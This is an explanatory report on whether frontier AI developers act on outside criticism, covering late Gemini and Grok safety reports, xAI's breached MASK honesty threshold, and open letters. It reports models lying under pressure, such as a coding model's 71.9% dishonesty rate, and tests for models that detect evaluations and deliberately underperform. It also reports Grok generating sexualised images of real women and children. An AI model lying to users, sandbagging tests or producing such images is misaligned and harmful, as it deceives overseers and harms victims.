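# Do frontier AI developers act on outside criticism of their safety practices?

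## What counts as acting on outside criticism

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They largely decide for themselves how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, how much to publish about the tests, and when the model is safe enough to release. Journalists, academics, campaign groups, government testers and ordinary users often object to those decisions. A company may reverse its decision within days, change part of what it does, argue back, or never reply. It takes some care to tell these outcomes apart, and more to tell whether the criticism influenced them.

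### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), a survey by the non-profit research group METR.

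In most frameworks, the company sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company promises stronger safeguards before release and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but it made this count before Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026.

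The tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could give serious help with harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For example, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out. Seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to bring out a model's full capability during testing, but an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether the company did so.

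The company reports the results in a system card (Google and some others say "model card"), a document published with a model that describes its testing, risks and safeguards. So the same company writes the rules, runs the tests and reports on how it did. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that under this arrangement companies put releasing a model ahead of their commitments when the two conflict. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this issue, so the argument comes from a party to the dispute. There is little real dispute, though, that the companies write the rules and check their own compliance.

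Outsiders can see little beyond these documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, who can send the model questions and read its answers. The few with deeper access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. System cards often left out the methods of outside tests and sometimes did not name the testers. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know these limits first-hand and also have a reason to want them lifted.

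### The Seoul commitments

Critics therefore rely heavily on the companies' public promises. The ones they cite most widely are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including all five named above, agreed to on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release announcing the agreement, gave the companies until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish safety frameworks. Four more companies have joined since.

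AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which is short, in an online archive of AI policy documents. The following parts matter most for later disputes.

| What the companies promised | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework focused on severe risks | A company may change its approach later if it explains the change and its reasons in public |
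| To assess risks before deploying a model, and during training "as appropriate" | The company decides which outside evaluations to consider |
| To set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it chose them | Each company chooses its own |
| Not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep risks below the thresholds | The company judges the remaining risk |
| To report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | No deadline and no set format |
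| To be open about how it carries out the commitments | An exception for details that would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit |
| To explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks and compliance | The explanation covers how outsiders take part "if at all" |
| To give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws | No mention of payment or legal protection |

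The commitments are voluntary, and the text creates no body to check compliance or punish a breach. They still help a critic who wants a testing report, because the critic can point out that the company said it would report on its models, rather than having to argue that it should. The argument then shifts to whether a late or thin report keeps that promise. Because the commitments set no deadline, a company can publish a report weeks after a release and maintain that it broke no commitment.

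### Five kinds of response

Sociologists have studied how companies react to protest for decades, mostly in industries such as clothing, food and banking. Balsiger (2014), in *Managing Protest*, sorts the reactions into six strategies: avoidance, acquiescence, compromise, sidestepping, confrontation and prevention. For criticism of AI developers a slightly different division into five is more useful:

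- Full change: the company does what the critics asked.
- Partial change: the company does some of it, or does it in a weaker form, or too late to serve part of its purpose.
- Dispute: the company answers that the critics are wrong and keeps its practice.
- Silence: the company neither answers nor changes anything that outsiders can see.
- Retaliation: the company acts against the critics, for instance by suing them or cutting off their access to its models.

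The first two correspond to acquiescence and compromise. The Equator Principles, which large banks drew up after campaigns over the social and environmental effects of their lending, are an example of compromise. The banks adopted several of the campaigners' demands, but applied them only to project finance and left out the accountability mechanisms that campaigners wanted. Balsiger treats both public argument and lawsuits as confrontation. It makes sense to separate them here because public argument leaves a researcher free to continue, while a threat to sue may stop the research and deter other researchers.

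This report has no separate category for sidestepping, where a company does something creditable that nobody asked for. For example, when environmentalists criticised Wal-Mart, the company increased its donations to conservation programmes. Under the definitions above, such a gesture does not count as a change, so the case is classed as dispute if the company also answered the criticism and as silence if it did not. The report also leaves out prevention, which covers what a company does before anyone has criticised it, such as monitoring the press.

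Announcements should be counted separately from actions. Companies sometimes publicly agree to a demand and then do nothing further, so a promise to publish a report counts as a change only once the company publishes it. A company can also move between categories, for example by disputing a criticism one week and giving way the next.

### How to tell whether the criticism was the cause

The most direct evidence is the company's own statement. A change counts as acknowledged if the company attributes it to the criticism, and not if it merely came afterwards. Such statements are good but not conclusive evidence. A company may credit its critics because listening looks better than being caught out, or deny their influence to avoid inviting more criticism.

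Timing is weaker evidence. A change within days of a criticism suggests a connection, unless the change would have taken months to prepare, in which case the company had probably started before the criticism. A long gap does not rule out a connection. Activists accused Nike of using sweatshop labour from the 1970s, but the company did not adopt a code of conduct for its factories until 1999, after protests at more than forty universities that had contracts with it.

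The more closely a change matches a request, the stronger the evidence that the company acted on it. Coincidence is unlikely if a researcher asks for a particular test on a particular model and the company then runs it. But almost anything a company publishes would fit a campaign's request for "more transparency". *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2026) shows how much this kind of evidence can establish when the data are good. The study tracked emissions of individual chemicals at individual plants and found that production-related emissions fell at firms that activist investors had targeted. It also found evidence that the firms were responding to the activists' specific demands, and ruled out lower production and plant closures as explanations.

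Attributing an AI developer's change to outside criticism requires ruling out three other explanations. The first is a new law. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that improves its framework as the law takes effect may be doing so to comply. The second is a competitor's move, which can prompt the same change. The third is that the company had already planned the change, which outsiders can check only if a dated document or an earlier announcement survives. Several critics also often ask for the same thing at once, in which case it may be possible to show that criticism mattered but not whose.

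Researchers who study larger industries can address rival explanations statistically. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009 to test whether firms became more open to activists after they began publishing social responsibility reports or set up a board committee on the subject. It paired each of 121 such adoptions with a similar firm that had not taken the step, and compared how the two treated shareholder proposals on social issues before and after. The adopters became more receptive relative to their pairs, and remained so up to four years later. The study also gives reason for caution about inferring cause from sequence. Shareholders submitted 194 proposals asking for such reports (many to firms that already published one), but in only three instances did a firm issue its first report in the year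 after a proposal. Only about a dozen AI companies publish safety frameworks, too few to match each with a convincingly similar company, so the evidence on AI developers has to come from individual cases.

### Two distortions in the record

Famous cases are easier to find than obscure ones, and they are not typical. The best-known figures on boycotts come from the management scholar Brayden King, who studied 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 that had been covered in five national newspapers (Kellogg School of Management, *Boycotts and the bottom line*, 2011). About 25% won a concession. McDonnell and colleagues searched a wider database of news and press releases for their 300 firms, found 210 boycotts, and got a similar figure, 22.4%. Both counts leave out boycotts that no one reported. Since King also found that companies concede more often when the press pays attention, both figures probably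 overstate how often boycotts succeed. Any list of AI controversies drawn from headlines must have the same bias.

Quiet fixes create a distortion in the opposite direction because they leave no public trace, particularly when a company learned of the problem under a confidential contract. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety issues in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. We know of those cases because someone chose to mention them. We cannot count the fixes that nobody mentioned or the complaints that companies quietly ignored, so we cannot calculate the rate at which developers act on criticism from the known successes and failures.

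### Why a company might give way

The cases can test five possible explanations for why a developer does or doesn't act on criticism: the cost of the change, how specific the request is, the critic's leverage, support among the company's staff, and whether the criticism comes before or after a model's release.

Leverage has the most research behind it. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that heavy press coverage of a boycott made the targeted company more likely to give in, especially if its reputation had recently declined. King's later work suggests that coverage works partly by lowering the share price. A boycotted company's stock fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage, whether or not customers stopped buying. *What drives firm response to stakeholders* (2014), from the Boston College Center for Corporate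 Citizenship, reports that firms also respond more to groups with greater financial assets, and to requests on issues that the public seems to regard as legitimate. But attention fades, and King has also suggested, in an article from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, that with so many companies now under attack, a target might do better to "wait it out". If that is right, staying silent can be sensible for a developer whose critics depend on news coverage.

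Staff support is a less obvious explanation. The best evidence for it comes from *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009), a study of how protest against genetic engineering in the 1980s affected six German pharmaceutical firms. Neither the executives nor the scientists took up the activists' cause, and the firms' public relations departments organised a counter-offensive. Even so, the protests weakened biotechnology's champions inside the firms and divided the leadership over it, and some firms shifted investment away from domestic projects. The effect varied with how each firm made decisions. Six firms are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible for AI developers, where some employees already share the critics' worries. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes the early successes of activism by AI researchers to a shared culture and to the bargaining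 power of scarce talent. That bargaining power depends on the labour market, which may have changed since 2020.

The simplest explanation seems to be that companies grant requests that are easy to meet and refuse those that would hurt their business, much as the banks did with the Equator Principles. A developer can easily publish a report that already exists, but holding back a finished model lets competitors get ahead. Companies may still agree to harder requests when their critics have enough leverage. The polluting firms in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* faced activists who owned their shares, and they paid for new equipment and process changes that hurt their financial performance.

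A request's specificity is hard to separate from how much it requires of the developer, because precise requests also tend to be small. "Publish the results of this test" is both clearer and less demanding than "take safety seriously". Cases where a critic asked for something precise but demanding, or vague but easy, help separate the two.

A company's past promises may also give its critics leverage. McDonnell and colleagues think that reports and committees made firms more receptive, even though the firms had adopted them in self-defence, because they gave activists information and made particular people answerable. Safety frameworks and system cards could work in the same way. But this leverage could also discourage companies from making promises, since a developer that publishes nothing gives its critics less to quote. Balsiger notes that activists tend to focus on firms that show some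 willingness to respond, because they can hold managers to their own declarations.

The effect of timing probably depends on what critics request. Before release, a developer can fix a model without taking anything away from users, but only testers with early access know what needs fixing, and they are often bound to secrecy. After release, anyone can examine the model and criticize it publicly. By then the developer can no longer do more pre-launch testing of that model, but it can still easily publish a missing report.

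## Google and xAI release models without safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety testing. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did the same with Grok 4. Critics of both releases wanted a system card, a specific request that took little work to meet, and both companies eventually published one. How they handled their later models is a better test of whether the criticism had a lasting effect.

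### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the first version of the model had no card because it was "experimental". Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests. Google releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, Doshi said, and publishes a card when the finished product launches. But as TIME later pointed out, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, days before Doshi's statement.

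Fortune magazine had also asked about the card, and on 2 April a Google spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the omission with three public promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar but looser pledges in a G7 code of conduct that October and in the Seoul commitments. The White House pledge applied most clearly, because Google was advertising that the new model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google also didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, or its American counterpart had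 examined this one.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, as it relabelled the model a "preview". The card was six pages long and contained little about safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He guessed that results were missing either because Google had released the model before it finished testing, or because it had a new policy of holding results back until the model was available to every user (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised a detailed technical report once the final version was out, and said it would publish such reports "once per model family".

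Google published more much sooner than that, adding a 17-page document on specific evaluations to the model card on 28 April. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in its version of 9 May, reports that the model had not reached any "critical capability level", the company's term for an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards. But the model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level. In response, Google planned to test its models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. People had been using the model for about a month before Google published its detailed results on hacking.

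The card leaves unclear whether Google had finished testing before the release. According to the card, tests on the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made Google confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The alert thresholds are meant to make this inference safe. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next scheduled tests will reach the critical level above that threshold. On that reasoning, Google did not need to complete the dangerous-capability evaluations of 2.5 Pro before releasing it. The spokesperson had told Fortune about "development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which the card lists separately from the dangerous-capability evaluations. Bankston's first guess could therefore be right even if everything Google told Fortune was true.

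The critics probably did not cause Google to publish the first card. Google had said on 2 and 3 April that one would come, and it may always have meant to publish it with the "preview". The April expansion is better evidence of influence. Bankston complained that specific results were missing, and eleven days later Google published many of them, even though it had recently said that the details would wait for the final version. Google never credited its critics. It could hardly have run all the tests in eleven days, so the criticism most likely led it to publish results it already had earlier than planned. The change was partial, because the information came too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model in its first weeks.

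### The parliamentarians' letter

Google published a longer technical report in late June. According to PauseAI's timeline of the case, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google had still not said in any document who its outside testers were or whether they included a government. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it billed a protest it had called for 30 June as its biggest so far. Its volunteers also emailed their members of parliament, asking them to sign an open letter.

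PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on 29 August, addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. It carried the signatures of 60 parliamentarians (since grown to 63) from Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. The letter accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and made three demands:

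1. Define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part, and exactly when.

Google disputed the accusation. In a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the company said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It added that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5.

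But Google also gave way on one point, telling TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. That met most of the first half of the third demand for one model. The letter very probably prompted this disclosure, since Google had left the same question unanswered in April and was now replying to a reporter who was writing about the letter. The disclosure also weakened Google's defence, because the company conceded that the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to release it.

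The parliamentarians had limited leverage. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. British legislators could in principle turn the voluntary promises into law, but the government had already delayed its plans to regulate AI.

### Google's later models

Google has mostly stopped releasing major models before publishing their model cards. Most of the dates below come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that gives only the latest version of each card.

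| Model | Public release | Safety report | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Card on 16 April, expanded on 28 April | At first a brief safety section, then dangerous-capability results |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card the same day, full report the same month | Results for each type of risk, with findings from unnamed outside testers |
| Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | No card of its own | Google published results a week later, in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card |
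| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Card the same day | A short summary of dangerous-capability results |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Card the same day, full report the same month | A long report with separate sections on outside testing |

The reports also contain more than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card did. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes outsiders' conclusions, some of them mildly unfavourable. The testers who looked at radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate" on a scale from minimal to catastrophic, although they judged its answers too incomplete to help an attacker much. They had worked on an earlier version of the model, so this time outside testing evidently began before the release. The report identifies them only as "third party evaluator(s)". The following month, Google DeepMind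 (2025) announced a closer partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and mentioned that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode test its models, including Gemini 3. The names are therefore public, but Google had been asked in the letter to state them for each release, along with the testing dates.

Google has kept its policy of publishing one full report per model family, which Bankston objected to. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a paragraph or two on each type of risk and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more. In July 2026 the Gemini 3 Pro report was still the only full one listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), called the summary in the model card "way better than nothing" but "rather unacceptable" for a frontier model.

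Google published a full safety report for its next model family, Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and announced in a second post on 13 October that it was open to developers and the public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers how Google drew out the model's full abilities, what independent testers did, and whether the model might have noticed the tests and deliberately underperformed. A companion post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), also disclosed a training mistake that had penalised a model's written reasoning.

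Google has not formally met the letter's first two demands. It seems never to have published a timeline for its reports, although releasing the card on the same day as the model achieves much of what a timeline would. It also has not adopted the letter's definition of deployment. The Gemini 3 Pro report says that Google tests a new frontier model for its "first external deployment", which is closer to the letter's view than the "experimental" argument was. But that rule covers only when Google tests a model, not when it must publish the results.

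The improvement can't be credited entirely to critics. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which imposes similar obligations on its signatories, both arrived between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google would therefore have had reason to improve its reporting even if no one had complained. But the embarrassment of April 2025 had also given the company a reason to avoid late model cards, and it has not used the "experimental" argument for any of the later models in the table.

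### The Deep Think dispute

The exception in the table came from Deep Think, which Google did not treat as a new model. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini generates several ideas in parallel and combines them, which takes more computing time but gives better answers on hard problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version without publishing safety results alongside it. The release was limited to subscribers of Google's most expensive plan and selected researchers and companies. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

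The Midas Project complained that Google was ignoring its own safety framework, which requires a further risk assessment when a new version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher recounts that when the group asked about this, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that model's existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Mowshowitz, the updated Deep Think had been running on that newer model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and subscribers had spent that week using Gemini 3.1 Pro while Google cited evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro.

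Mowshowitz also reports that Google corrected its first statement. Google ultimately said that the framework did not strictly require new tests, but that the company had run some and would share the results soon.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google in part. He argued that a model's abilities now depend on how much computing power it can spend on a question, so anyone who built the right software around Gemini 3 Pro and paid for enough computing could already outperform Deep Think. He thought companies should test a model with a large computing budget from the start, and that a mode like Deep Think would then add little new risk. Mowshowitz replied that Google owed tests to the public either way. If outsiders could match Deep Think with their own software, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way at release. If they could not, Deep Think was a new capability that needed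 its own tests.

Google's history also counts against its position. In August 2025 it gave an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its own model card. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, that version reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. A later analysis did rule it out. The base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached only the cyber threshold, so testing it alone would have missed the warning.

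Google ran most of its Gemini 3.1 Pro tests in Deep Think mode and found that the model reached no critical level. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google took computing costs into account. These results suggest that users were not in much danger during the week without a report, but they don't resolve the complaint about the delay.

Google probably ran these tests before anyone complained, because a week is a short time for a full evaluation. The complaint may have forced the correction about what Google had tested, a smaller achievement than prompting the tests. In April 2026 Google issued version 3.1 of its framework, which clarifies when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model, the point in dispute. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes the new text mainly as a better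 presentation of existing rules and connects it to Google's legal obligations.

### Grok 4

xAI started from further behind. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that, as Dataconomy reported, applied only to unspecified future models. The company then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version. When it released Grok 4 in July without a system card, researchers at rival companies criticised it by name, which is rare. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch without documenting any safety testing, while conceding that the other companies' practices had problems too. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but the results were not public.

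Both critics worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged. But they knew what it takes to produce a card, so they could say with some authority that xAI was falling short of normal industry practice.

xAI (2025) issued its Risk Management Framework on 20 August and published its first model card at about the same time, some six weeks after Grok 4 came out. TIME wrote on 29 August that Grok 4 still had no safety report, but this was out of date. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, already refers to a Grok 4 card and repeats most of its tests. The card for this next release was fairly informative, with figures on how often the model helped with harmful tasks and how it scored on tests of biological weapons knowledge. xAI didn't say why it had changed its practice. The rebukes may have helped, but the company had been promising a framework since February and was already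 three months late.

### xAI's honesty threshold

The August framework set a limit that outsiders could check. To be fit for deployment, a model had to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. MASK uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes, then repeats them in situations that encourage lying. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief but contradicts it under pressure. This was the only numerical limit in the framework's section on loss of control, the risk that an AI system escapes human direction.

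In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, called the threshold "comically bad" and argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, so a model could pass easily and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman reposted the critique a week later and noted that xAI had not replied.

Within a week of publishing the framework, xAI had a model that failed even this test. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released it anyway. Its card reports the score but does not mention the limit, and gives several reasons for not worrying:

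- xAI designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.
- The high score might partly come from safety training that teaches the model to answer every request without a clear harmful purpose.
- The model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks, so its overall risk was low.

The second reason has some merit. A model that follows instructions will also lie when instructed to, which is different from planning to deceive its developers. The first reason is weaker. The framework makes no exception for coding models, and according to the same model card, people can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher adds that a coding agent may pose a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot because it takes actions on a computer. xAI left the limit in place and released a model that exceeded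 it. If it had concluded that MASK was the wrong test for coding models, it could have amended the framework before the release and explained why, as the Seoul commitments allow.

*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew's article in The Information, brought the breach to a wider audience just after California's governor had signed SB 53. xAI did not withdraw the model. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking had a dishonesty rate of 49%, one point below the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but also says it is "just below the threshold", so it must be the dishonesty rate.) xAI may have trained the model to lie less because of the criticism, or the result may be chance. Either way, the rule still allows a model to lie on nearly half of the questions, which was Stein-Perlman's original objection.

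xAI's justification appeared in the card before critics had noticed the breach, so it doesn't count as a reply to them. To the criticism itself, xAI's response was silence. The framework has since changed, for a reason that the company states openly. xAI (2025) replaced it on 31 December with a version written to comply with the California law, and xAI (2026) issued another the following June that borrows terms from the EU's code of practice. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for xAI, but in August 2025 there was no penalty at all.

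### Grok's sexualised images

xAI moved much faster when regulators stepped in. Around the turn of 2026, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, were asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. The chatbot complied in public replies, on a very large scale. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics dismissed as charging for the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. That same day X said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users as well, and would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

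The change was partial. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still get it to produce some sexualised images of people who had not consented. But xAI made the change within days, and restricting a popular feature is a bigger sacrifice for a company than publishing a document.

Regulators' threats are the most likely cause of X's new restrictions. Dataconomy had already mentioned a report in May 2025 that Grok would remove clothing from photographs of women on request, and whatever xAI did about it then did not prevent the events of January. Some of the restrictions also block images only where they are illegal, which suggests that X was responding to legal risk. The comparison with the honesty threshold is imperfect, since the images had identifiable victims and attracted far more press coverage than a benchmark score could. But unlike Stein-Perlman, who could only publish criticism,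 Ofcom could fine the company and governments could block its service.

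## Open letters to AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Companies can usually ignore open letters. Tens of thousands of people signed letters asking AI developers to stop building more powerful models, but none of them stopped. Smaller groups had more success when they asked for something easy to grant, such as fairer terms for departing staff, or when they wrote to officials who could block a company's plans.

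### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request applied only to the few companies able to train such models, not to other research or products already on sale. It suggested defining "more powerful" by the amount of computation used in a training run.

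More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

In March 2023, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, a request that would have been very expensive to grant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's existing plans and made no commitment to pause. In May, during the six months, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it released that December as a rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated xAI earlier in the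 month it came out.

A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up (*The Pause Letter*, 2024). This is good evidence that the organisers failed, since they would have liked to claim success.

Governments were more responsive. Aguirre lists President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU's AI Act. The letter doesn't deserve full credit for any of these, and the EU had proposed its law two years earlier. But the letter drew attention to the subject, and one of its signatories, Ian Hogarth, later chaired the British government taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Even so, six months after the letter, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained of "lots of photo opportunities,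 but not enough action" in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023).

The institute had suspected that the labs would like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors continued. It hoped that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. But the letter gave no company a way to check that the others had stopped, so stopping first would have been a large risk. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different, one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but didn't ask them to do anything.

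### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute made another appeal on 22 October 2025, a date that Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause the institute had called for earlier, it has no fixed end date and might never end.

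The organisers assembled a much broader group than in 2023. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and a papal adviser, according to the current online version of the institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The AI Safety Newsletter soon reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the total had reached 71,390 by July 2026.

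The organisers relied on public opinion for leverage, but they overstated their support. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the institute's own poll, 5% of respondents supported the current lack of regulation, but not all of the other 95% had said they opposed a race. More relevantly, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is a clear majority, but public opinion could hurt the companies only if customers left or legislators acted.

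No developer complied. Nine months later, employees of the leading companies wrote in their own statement that those companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, a likely step towards superintelligence. In September 2026, the institute's policy director was still urging the public to pressure the companies, this time for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

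### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI yielded within a week to criticism of its contracts with departing employees. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, stood to lose nearly $2 million.

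Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He called himself "genuinely embarrassed" by the clause and said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained documents that cast doubt on his account. According to Gizmodo, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

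On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" and promised to remove the terms from future exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also quotes an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for "the distress this has caused".

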